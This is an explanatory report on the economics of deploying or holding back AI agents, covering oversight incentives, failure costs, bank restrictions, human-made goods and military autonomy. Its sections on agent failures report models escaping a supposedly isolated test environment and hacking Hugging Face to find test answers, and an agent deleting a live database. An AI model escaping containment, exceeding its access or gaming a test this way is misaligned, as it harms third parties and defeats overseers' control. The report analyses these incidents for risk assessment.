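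At 99%, by contrast, the firm that checks everything spends $4,150, including $3,000 on checking, while its rival spends $1,000 and disappoints one client. Whether checking is still worthwhile depends on how serious that one failure is. A faulty advertising video might lead to a refund, but a faulty building plan could lead to a collapsed roof.

Agents are less than 99% reliable in most office work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

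### Why oversight becomes more expensive

A firm can have a person supervise its AI and still get very little oversight. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) argue that the better AI becomes, the harder and costlier it is to motivate people to watch it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that modern AI tends to fail rarely but unpredictably, and that its failures can be expensive.

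The problem arises when the employer can't see whether the reviewer is really checking and pays only for correct results. Let *p* be the chance that the AI makes a mistake. Suppose that a careful check costs the reviewer $3 worth of effort and catches 90% of mistakes, and that the employer pays a bonus *B* whenever the final result is right. Checking raises the reviewer's chance of getting the bonus by only 0.9*p*, because the result is usually right anyway. The reviewer will therefore make the effort only if

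0.9 × *p* × *B* ≥ $3

Here is what that implies if each mistake that gets through costs the firm $10,000.

| AI's error rate *p* | Bonus needed per item | Damage that checking prevents per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 | $900 |
| 1% | $333 | $90 |
| 0.1% | $3,333 | $9 |

In every row, the check prevents more damage than the $3 of effort it takes. But at an error rate of 1%, the employer would have to pay $333 to prevent $90 of damage, so it stops trying to motivate the reviewer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

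Many real reviewers take pride in their work, and they can lose their jobs or licences if they approve something disastrous. Employers can also pay reviewers to check carefully. If a firm planted a known mistake in one item out of 20 and paid $67 for each one the reviewer caught, a careful check would earn the reviewer about $3 per item on average, however rarely the AI failed. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted mistakes from real ones.

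Without an arrangement like this, a firm may pay people to approve work they barely read. It then pays for supervision while still taking on much of the risk of autonomy, and it may believe it is being careful. This probably makes it less competitive than if it checked the work properly or didn't check it at all.

### Where supervision keeps most of the gain

Supervised AI keeps most of the benefit where checking the work is much quicker than doing it. For example, a client can judge in a minute a logo that took two days to make. Supervised AI also does well where the software can flag the cases that need attention. In the invoice estimates from *MADP*, most of the staff savings remained with human checks in place.

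Supervised AI does badly where checking its work means repeating it. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to decide a refund request, and spends four of them reading the case. To check an AI's decision properly, the employee must still read the case, so supervised AI saves at most a fifth of the time, while an autonomous agent saves nearly all of it. Supervised AI also does badly where delay causes harm. If an attacker breaks into a network at 3 a.m., an agent that needs approval may be unable to act until morning.

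The effect on a firm depends on how much of its business consists of such work. At Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12% more finished software, a firm could produce the same amount with about 11% less labour. For a retailer that spends 2% of its revenue on programmers, the saving is about 0.2% of revenue, which it would hardly notice. For a software company that spends 40%, the saving is about 4.3%. If rivals passed all of that on to customers, matching their prices without the saving would use up most of a 5% profit margin. The data end in March 2026, so the limit may be higher for today's agents.

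A cautious organisation can let an agent work alone on a copy of its systems and have a person approve the result, rather than each step, before it affects anything real. Most of the software projects did roughly this, and it lets agents work in parallel and overnight. It helps less with payments, emails and other actions that have no draft to test, and it works only if the agent cannot leave the copy.

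## What do agent failures cost, and when does waiting pay?

An organisation that declines to deploy agents gives up some savings but avoids some losses, the *h* in the accounting test. The evidence on *h* is much thinner than the evidence on productivity, and consists mostly of individual incidents, a few cost estimates and many surveys by companies that sell AI software.

### Damage to systems and customers

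An agent with access to live systems can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes how a coding agent in April 2026 deleted a live database and all its backups in nine seconds. *AI agents behaving badly*, by the English accountancy body ICAEW, describes a similar accident in which a Greek photographer asked an agent to sort his files and lost all of them. He admitted he was partly to blame for trusting it so much.

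Data breaches that involved shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval, cost an average of $5.39 million, according to IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, which Mills cites. For a firm with $500 million in revenue, that is about 1.1% of one year's revenue, so one such breach every ten years adds only 0.1% to *h*. For a firm with $50 million in revenue, the same breach would cost almost 11% of one year's revenue, about twice the 5% margin in the worked example, although small firms' breaches probably cost less than the average.

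IBM's figure covers only data breaches, and shadow AI includes chatbots as well as agents. It is still a warning to cautious employers, because staff may use agents anyway if a firm bans them without enforcing the ban. The firm would then forgo most of the savings and keep some of the risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure so far hurt a company that had not deployed the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for answers to the test. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, and the models also entered accounts on four other services, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

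The lasting damage seems to have been modest. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, though it was still checking whether any customer data was affected. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

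OpenAI had costs too. It spent 3 million hours of processor time investigating, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). Some or all of this may have come out of its existing research budget, which would have slowed its research. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in August the company said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

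Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences against future attacks. By late July OpenAI had committed to neither, and Hugging Face had not sued, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The $100 million is not an estimate of the damage.

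Hugging Face could not have avoided this attack by declining to deploy agents itself. Declining prevents failures of a firm's own agents but gives it little protection from other people's, which can attack cautious and careless firms alike. For this reason, *h* covers only failures of a firm's own agents.

### Lawsuits and investigations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable",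 according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), and one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. OpenAI also faces an investigation by Alabama and an earlier suit that asks a court to stop its agents from hacking again. It says the earlier suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

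Ordinary damages grow with the harm, so they add to *h*, whereas an order to give up profits would reduce *g* by taking away what the firm gained by being careless. Such an order could be expensive even if the harm was small.

Most firms that use agents are unlikely to face a case like this one. A firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier will probably have to sort out a refund and apologise. Liability rules determine how much of a larger loss the firm bears, and Forlini notes that the law is still unclear on whether an agent counts as an extension of the company that runs it.

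### How many firms have had an agent go wrong?

In a 2026 Harris Poll, 53% of British chief information officers (CIOs) said they had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. The average across eight countries was 31%, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, paid for the poll, and its executives used the results to argue that companies need better control over their agents.

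The British figure of 53% probably comes from a small sample. The poll covered 685 CIOs in total, and IT Brief UK reports that an earlier Dataiku poll of 600 CIOs included only 75 from Britain, all at large organisations. If the later poll included about as many, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. Sampling error alone would probably not explain the gap between Britain and the average, but British CIOs may simply run more agents or take a stricter view of what breaks policy.

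Other polls give quite different results. ServiceNow, whose business software includes controls for agents, found that 88% of British firms had had an "agentic security incident" within a year (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year*). Gravitee, another software vendor, puts the share of firms at half (DIGIT, 2026, *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents*). The wide range suggests that the results depend heavily on what each pollster counts as an incident.

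Even a perfect poll of this kind would not be enough to estimate *h*, which requires the number of failures per agent and the cost of each. The poll would count a firm that misdirected one email the same as a firm that lost its database, and a firm with 500 agents the same as a firm with one.

In the Dataiku poll, only 49% of the British CIOs said they could produce a record explaining what an agent had done, and 68% said they would need more than 24 hours to detect one that was misbehaving. Judging by the database case, an agent can finish doing damage long before then.

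### Reversing a deployment

Some firms have replaced staff with AI and then changed their minds. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank apologised, admitted it still needed the jobs and let the staff keep them.

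In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person, but kept the assistant, which still handled most enquiries.

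Neither company published what its reversal cost. These cases may not be typical, because a bank apologising to its staff is more likely to make the news than a firm quietly refilling a few posts. The figures below are invented to illustrate the possible costs.

Suppose a firm replaces ten clerks, who each cost $50,000 a year, with an agent that costs $100,000 a year. The firm saves $400,000 a year but pays $125,000 in severance, which is three months' wages for each clerk. Hiring and training ten new clerks would cost another $150,000. If the firm reverses its decision after a year, it is still $125,000 ahead, but if it does so after six months, it has lost $75,000. Neither figure includes revenue lost from customers who left because of bad service.

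A firm can therefore afford to reverse a deployment if the agent does reasonably well for a year or more, but an early failure is expensive. Managers may also be too impatient. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* reports another Dataiku poll, in which 74% of data leaders said they would return work to people if AI made errors more than 6% of the time. They would then have to find people who can do the work, which is easier for firms that used supervised AI because they still employ staff who know it.

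### Losing the skill to supervise

Staff who stay may get worse at the work if an agent does it for them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails.

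Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents overload people. They produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keep asking for permission. People tire of this and approve requests without much thought. Because they now seldom weigh evidence or solve problems themselves, they also become worse at noticing when something is wrong. Developers may then treat the hasty approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, which would favour agents with easily approved plans over those with correct ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe this last step as a risk, not an observed effect.

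Their evidence comes from other people's research. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connections between brain regions than people who wrote without one. In another study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

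This evidence supports the first half of the argument better than the second. The programmers checked badly, but the study does not show that they had lost an ability to check well. The essay experiment had only 54 participants, and weaker brain connectivity during one task does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

Medicine provides a more direct test. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain part of the drop.

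The clinics' system only made suggestions, and the doctors decided. A firm that uses only supervised AI may therefore lose skills as well. Only a firm that refuses AI altogether clearly avoids the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine user judges a finished result, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This difference makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

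Their proposed remedies include rotating staff between tasks, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and having staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. If staff worked without AI one day in twenty, the firm would give up about 5% of the time that AI saves. Nobody knows whether that is enough practice, but the small loss of time suggests that skill loss is a better reason to practise than to refuse agents outright.

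### The option value of waiting

Firms that don't adopt agents now can still adopt them later. If agents are getting safer, a firm can gain by waiting even when adopting today would be profitable.

Suppose that an agent is worth *G* a year to a firm over the next five years. If the firm adopts now, there is a 10% chance that the agent causes a loss of 30 at some point. If it waits a year, it gets only four years of *G*, but safeguards have improved and the chance of the loss is 2%. The expected values are

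adopt now: 5*G* − 0.10 × 30 = 5*G* − 3

wait a year: 4*G* − 0.02 × 30 = 4*G* − 0.6

Waiting costs one year of *G* and saves 2.4 in expected losses, so it wins when *G* is below 2.4.

| Yearly gain *G* | Adopt now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3.4 | Wait |
| 2.4 | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 4 | 17 | 15.4 | Adopt now |

Adopting now beats never adopting whenever *G* is above 0.6. A manager who compares only those two choices will adopt too early if *G* is between 0.6 and 2.4.

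A second year of waiting is much harder to justify. If it lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, it saves only 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if *G* is below 0.3. Waiting makes sense while the risk is falling quickly, but having waited once is not in itself a reason to wait again.

The calculation assumes that agents become safer during the year of waiting. Firms might instead only learn whether their work is unsuitable for agents. Suppose that ten of every 100 firms would suffer the loss, and that waiting lets eight of those ten discover this and never deploy. A waiting firm then gets 0.92 × 4*G* − 0.6 on average, because eight firms in 100 never earn *G*. Under these assumptions, waiting is better only when *G* is below about 1.8.

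Competition also lowers the threshold. If a year's delay loses the firm customers worth 1, waiting is better only when *G* is below 1.4. A loss that would bankrupt the firm raises the threshold, because the firm would lose its future profits as well as the 30.

### What late adopters gain and lose

Late adopters can buy tools that others have tested. CIO Dive reports that nearly three in four CIOs in a Dataiku poll regretted a major decision about an AI vendor or platform that they had made in the previous 18 months. Some may regret which vendor they chose rather than when they chose it, and Dataiku stands to gain if they switch. But many firms do seem to have hurried. In a survey by the company Monte Carlo, cited by ICAEW, 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared.

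Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, chose to wait. Rakesh Jain, its head of cloud and AI engineering, told a conference in late 2025 that it would rather buy agents from its existing software suppliers than build its own, except where the suppliers left gaps. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reports that he also wants doctors to validate everything before anyone acts on it. He was waiting partly to avoid paying twice for the same thing, so caution only partly explains the decision.

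Late adopters also learn from other companies' failures. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three unrelated cases of its models doing something similar. But late adopters can learn only from what others disclose, and the companies with the most informative failures often have good reasons to say little about them.

The losses from waiting are harder to see. An early adopter builds up records of which tasks its agents get wrong, and its staff learn how to instruct and check them. A late adopter can buy the same agent but not that experience, so it may still go through the early dip in performance. If it has also refused supervised AI, it may struggle to recruit programmers.

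A firm that waited during 2025 probably did not fall far behind. Gerut reports that Dev Rishi of Rubrik, a data-security company, met executives from 180 companies that year and found none that had reached what he considered full autonomy. Half were still experimenting. Waiting through 2027 could leave a firm much further behind, because agents now do far more.

While they wait, firms can also document how they work, test agents on copies of their systems and restrict what any software can access. In IBM's report, 92% of AI-related breaches were at organisations without basic access controls. Much of the fall in risk may therefore come from the firm's own preparation rather than from better agents. A firm that waits without preparing might still face a risk close to 10%, while one that has already prepared may have little reason to wait.

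### Costs that fall on others

These sums count only the firm's own gains and losses. Suppose the failure in the example also costs other people 30. Waiting a year then reduces everyone's combined expected losses by 4.8, of which the firm's share is 2.4. If *G* is between 2.4 and 4.8, the firm does better by adopting now, but everyone together would be better off if it waited. Hugging Face, for example, had to pay for its own clean-up although it had no say in how OpenAI tested its models.

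Early adopters' failures also show other firms what to avoid, a benefit the early adopters don't count. If every firm waits for someone else to go first, the risk may stay at 10% for longer, which is one reason the market in Choi and colleagues' model can have too few launches. This is a reason to want some firms to adopt early, preferably in work where a failure would hurt mainly the firm itself.

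## Which firms are holding back, and what lets them do so?

Several large and mid-sized US banks have restricted their own AI agents since the Hugging Face incident. People in the industry told Reuters in November 2026 that banks are limiting how long an agent can keep working and separating it from critical systems. The banks are also keeping passwords and records out of its reach, and planning how to carry on if they have to shut it down. One source said the incident had made banks warier of adopting the latest AI models.

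The banks are limiting their use of agents rather than refusing them, so they keep some of the benefit. Limiting how long an agent runs, for example, can take little staff time. Suppose an agent works eight hours a day, can go wrong at any moment, and then does damage until somebody checks it at the end of its session. A failure lasts four hours on average if the agent runs in a single eight-hour session, but half an hour if it runs in one-hour sessions. If each check takes a clerk five minutes, the seven extra checks take 35 minutes a day. But a time limit would not have saved the database that a coding agent deleted in nine seconds, because only restricted access prevents damage that fast.

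Firms in other industries also seem wary. In the Infosys survey that Business Standard describes, only 12% of enterprises were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 16% said their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents. Some of this caution is about cost. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, told the newspaper that most enterprises should use cheaper, less capable models for now, only partly for security reasons.

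### Blocking customers' agents

US banks also keep out agents that work for their customers, and here safety is harder to separate from profit. A customer can give an AI assistant a username and password and ask it to pay bills or move savings. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let such agents log in or make transactions, and that JPMorgan will block them until its own protective tools are ready. Morgan Stanley has started to block them too, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

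The safety concerns are reasonable. Bank executives told Mills they struggle to determine whether a customer authorised an agent or the agent is acting on its own. Bank of America wants to settle who is liable when an agent authorises a payment, and thinks a person should approve money leaving an account.

But the banks would also lose a lot of money if agents worked perfectly. American current accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, so a household with $10,000 in one earns $10 a year. An agent that moved the money to an account paying 3.3% would earn the household $330 a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

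Concern for safety and a wish to protect deposits can each explain what the banks have done so far. Most have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets an agent view an account but not make changes to it. Once banks can verify that a customer approved a transfer, a bank that cares only about safety should let agents move savings to a better-paying rival, while a bank that is protecting its deposits will look for another reason to refuse.

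A firm that blocks agents may also lose customers. Ginzburg (2026) argues in *If you block an AI agent* that an assistant that can't complete a booking on one site will book elsewhere, remember what worked, and never tell the customer that the first site was an option, so the firm loses the sale without noticing. Ginzburg runs Encore AI, which sells agents, and he offers no figures for lost sales. His company tested more than 1,500 organisations and found that 94% could not accept a direct connection from an agent, while 26% blocked agents that identified themselves. As long as nearly every site is unable to accept direct connections, an agent has few better places to go, so a firm probably loses little by not accepting them either, though it will lose more once some of its rivals do.

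Encore's test also points to a weakness in the bans, which may mainly keep out agents that identify themselves. A bank can easily stop those, but an agent that uses a customer's password in an ordinary browser gets through, and the bank has to find it afterwards from traces such as clicks and pauses.

### What companies disclose, and why they drop projects

Reuters learned about the banks' internal limits from unnamed sources. Public company documents would probably have been less help. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched such documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900 for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. The estimate for the top 1,000 is 62%, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.

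Companies that acknowledged risks wrote mostly about discrimination, cyberattacks, fraud, privacy and the devaluing of human creativity. Almost none mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Saeri and colleagues note that they studied what companies disclose, and that a company may control its agents much more or less strictly than its documents suggest. They gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the summer's incidents. They want companies to report on a standard set of risks, and cite Britain's requirement that listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

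When a company does drop an AI project, safety is often not the reason. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed about 160 sources and sorted the reasons for abandoning or never building AI systems into six groups:

- ethical concerns, including unsafe use and loss of human control
- objections from employees, users or campaigners
- technical trouble, such as poor data or weak performance
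- changes in the organisation's priorities or leadership
- shortages of money, skills or computing power
- legal worries, including liability

One study collected real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that organisations often stop AI projects for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Researchers who study responsible AI tend to emphasise the ethical reasons. Public cases probably exaggerate them too, because campaigners publicise the systems they helped to stop, while organisations rarely announce that a project ran out of money.

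A low rate of agent use is therefore weak evidence of restraint as defined here. A firm that gave up on an agent because its customer records were disorganised will try again once they are in order. But commercial reasons can make caution last longer. A bank that limits its agents because it fears lawsuits will keep doing so as long as it can be sued, even if its next chief executive thinks agents are safe.

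### Firms that sell human work

A few firms advertise that they don't use AI. The best documented is Games Workshop, the British company that makes Warhammer miniatures. Its *Half-yearly report* (2026), published in January, describes a "very cautious" internal policy that allows no AI-generated content and no AI in the design process. The company was also hiring more artists, writers and sculptors. Its *Annual report 2026* (2026), published in July, repeats that the company keeps AI out of product design and the creation of its fictional worlds. Its stated reason is protecting the integrity and ownership of its intellectual property, rather than safety.

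The policy covers generated content and design work. It does not mention agents, so an agent that reordered cardboard boxes would not obviously break it. The company is not against automation, and its next warehouse will have newer robots than the current one. It admits that it finds it difficult to claim it uses no AI outside the design studio, because suppliers now build AI into their software "whether we like it or not".

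Games Workshop had a record year to May 2026, with revenue up 6.8% to £659.7 million and pre-tax profit up 4.9% to £275.7 million. The accounting test helps explain why it can afford its policy. Its design studio employs about 460 people and cost £21.9 million, or 3.3% of revenue. Even if AI could do all the studio's work for nothing, *g* from design would be 3.3%, against a pre-tax margin of 42%. For comparison, the company expects new American tariffs to cost it about £13 million this year, or 2% of revenue, which it treats as an ordinary cost of trading abroad.

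This estimate of *g* leaves out any extra sales from designing more products faster. But nobody else can sell Warhammer, and the company's 598 shops stock only its own goods. It raised prices by an average of 3% during the year. Its sales had already been growing for ten years, so the AI policy is unlikely to have made it so profitable.

Keeping the promise takes some effort, because customers can no longer assume that a badly drawn hand is a person's work. After a few errors in how its marketing showed its products, the company investigated to make sure that nobody had used AI, and concluded that people had made the mistakes.

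Other brands make narrower promises. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, lists Dove's commitment never to use AI to represent real bodies, alongside Lego and Polaroid advertising that celebrates human creativity and analogue photography. Dove could keep its commitment and still use agents to buy advertising space and pay suppliers, so its stance is poor evidence of how a firm fares without agents.

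Trade rules can protect firms that sell human work. In September 2026, UK Games Expo, a large tabletop games convention, banned products made "completely or in significant part" with AI, though it still allows spell checking and help with production or accessibility. *UK Games Expo bans AI-generated work via a new policy* (Chan, 2026) reports that the organisers can close the stand of an exhibitor who refuses to remove such products. Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) criticises a game publisher's stricter ban. Like the Amish rules, a convention's ban binds direct competitors, but it covers only what they sell at that convention.

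### Will customers pay for human work?

The closest evidence on *q*, the premium customers would pay for caution, comes from experiments on human-made goods. The only one of these that used real money found no premium.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market for computer games. Participants took a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI working alone wrote one set of instructions for the same coding agent and could not test the result. Consumers tried a game, then stated how much they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The payment rule gave them no reason to misstate the amount.

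In the first study, with 296 people, consumers offered an average of 37 cents for the games that people had directed and 47 cents for those the AI had designed alone. The researchers then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, whose games did better than the amateurs' but still fetched less than the AI's. Another 549 consumers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative.

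Consumers paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they weren't told who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they were, a difference that could easily be chance. When they weren't told, they couldn't guess either, putting the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the others.

The human designers also used a coding agent, so the experiment compares people directing AI with AI working alone, which is close to the choice between supervised AI and an autonomous agent. The people made the product slightly worse, although the professionals had predicted that their own games would fetch 17 cents more than the AI's. Managers who keep people in charge of design may also overestimate how much those people add.

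Experiments that ask people what they think instead of asking them to pay give the opposite result. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people saw the same work under different labels. They rated paintings less beautiful and less valuable if they thought a machine had made them, and several studies found similar effects for music and news headlines. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

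People lose nothing by giving a low rating, which may explain part of the difference. The products also differ, since people often value a painting partly for who made it but play a one-minute game for fun. Most business services seem more like the game, because clients care more about whether a tax return is correct than whether a person prepared it. But clients also have to trust their accountant, and an untrustworthy one can do them far more harm than a dull game can.

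None of these experiments measured what people would pay for safety, such as having a person approve every large bank transfer. They also tested goods, not human service. Klarna's decision to let customers always reach a person suggests that some customers value human service, but not that they would pay more for it.

A small firm can benefit from declining agents even if few customers would pay more for that choice. Suppose that 10% of customers would pay 6% more to a firm that keeps people in charge, and the rest would pay nothing extra. A firm small enough to serve only those customers has a *q* of 6%. With a *g* of 4% and an *h* of 1%, as in the worked example, declining agents leaves it three points ahead. A firm that needs the whole market would have an average *q* of at most 0.6%, even if it could charge only the willing customers more, so declining agents would leave it at least 2.4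 points behind.

### What shelters a cautious firm

Things other than a premium can protect a cautious firm, and each of those below affects a different part of the accounting test.

| Shelter | How it helps | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Gives the firm a large margin *r* to spend | Games Workshop owns Warhammer | Customers move to another hobby |
| Loyal customers | Raise *q*, or leave slowly when rivals are cheaper | Buyers who object to AI art | They stop being able to tell, or to care |
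| Regulated entry | Keeps out new rivals that would cut prices | Banks need a licence to take deposits | Regulators admit new competitors |
| High cost of error | Raises *h*, so restraint costs less | Payments that are hard to reverse | Agents become more reliable |
| Patient owners | Accept a lower margin for longer | Owners who plan to pass on a family firm | They sell, or run out of money |

Large American banks have several of these at once. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on customers' agents. Because the biggest banks all restrict agents, none loses customers to another by doing so. A smaller bank that pays 4% on savings would gain deposits if agents could move money freely, so it is the most likely to let them in and to lobby for rules that require other banks to do the same.

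Patient owners give a firm time but don't make restraint cheaper. In the thin-margin case in the accounting test, a firm loses 0.5% of its revenue each year, so cash worth 5% of revenue would last ten years if the loss did not grow. Its owners would have to accept the steady loss of that cash, and few shareholders in a listed company would agree to that.

Firms that are well sheltered from competition are also a poor guide to firms that aren't. A regional haulage company with a 2% margin, plenty of competitors and customers who care only about price has almost none of Games Workshop's advantages. If agents save hauliers much money, the company will have to use them or find a specialised trade, such as moving museum pieces, where an error would be very expensive.

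### Pressure to adopt

Software suppliers may undermine a firm's decision not to use AI agents before pressure from competitors does. If its accounting package comes with an agent built in, the firm has to find the setting, turn it off, and check it again after each update. A small firm without an IT department will probably miss some of these settings and end up with agents it never decided to adopt.

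Banks face similar pressure from customers who hand their passwords to an AI assistant. Bank executives told Mills that they accept customers will want agents, and that they need a middle way. Recruits also put pressure on firms, mainly those that refuse AI altogether, because many programmers are reluctant to work without it.

Managers can also see other companies adopting AI. Saeri and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that used AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. The share for all businesses was 22%. These figures count any use of AI, so they overstate how many rivals have autonomous agents, but a board that sees them may not ask about the difference.

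There is less evidence that investors punish restraint. Games Workshop's shares fell by as much as 6.5% on the day of its record results, but Retail Gazette's *Games Workshop shares slide as tariff warning overshadows record profit* (2026) attributes this to the company's warnings about tariffs and the price of plastic. *Warhammer : Des profits records, mais 25 % de valeur boursière envolée* (loicchezgusco, 2026), an article on a French-language games site, reports that the shares had lost about a quarter of their value by October. That fall may have nothing to do with AI, and a company with a 42% margin is a poor test of investors' patience. Investors would be more likely to object to restraint at a firm whose profits were falling while its rivals cut staff.

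### The missing comparison

No study has yet tracked firms that refuse agents and comparable firms that adopt them over time. The surveys and company accounts in earlier sections compare AI users with non-users, most of whom had no particular objection to AI. Firms that do object are hard to find because they seldom publish their limits, and those that do publish a policy are often restricting generated pictures and text rather than agents.

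The selection effect could also run in reverse, with more profitable firms declining agents, and a simple comparison would then make restraint look much better than it is. Suppose that declining agents costs every firm two points of margin. Firms that would otherwise earn 20% can afford this and decline, while firms that would otherwise earn 5% can't and adopt. The cautious firms then report margins of 18% and the adopters 5%, so restraint appears to add 13 points when it actually costs two.

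A better study would record each firm's policy on agents before its results were known, separate agents from generated content, and keep counting firms that closed. It would also need some firms to adopt agents for reasons unrelated to their performance, as might happen when a software default changes. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several of its plans in August 2026, firms on those plans did not choose the date. Researchers could compare these firms with similar firms on other plans, though firms had chosen their plans, and many would have changed the setting back.

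## Can armed forces and governments hold back when rivals do not?

The argument from competition is stronger in defence than in most businesses, because armed forces may discover only in combat that they have fallen behind. It now appears in American policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

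### Why war might punish restraint

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The simplest argument for such weapons is speed, since a ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a special review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons. It exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they aim at equipment rather than people.

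Jamming is another argument for autonomous weapons. A pilot steers a remote-controlled drone over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A drone that needs the pilot's approval can then no longer attack, while one that can choose a target itself may still do so.

Large numbers of weapons also overwhelm human operators. Suppose 100 drones attack a base within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one. One operator can judge 12 drones in that time, so the base needs nine operators or an automatic mode. It would need 84 operators against 1,000 drones.

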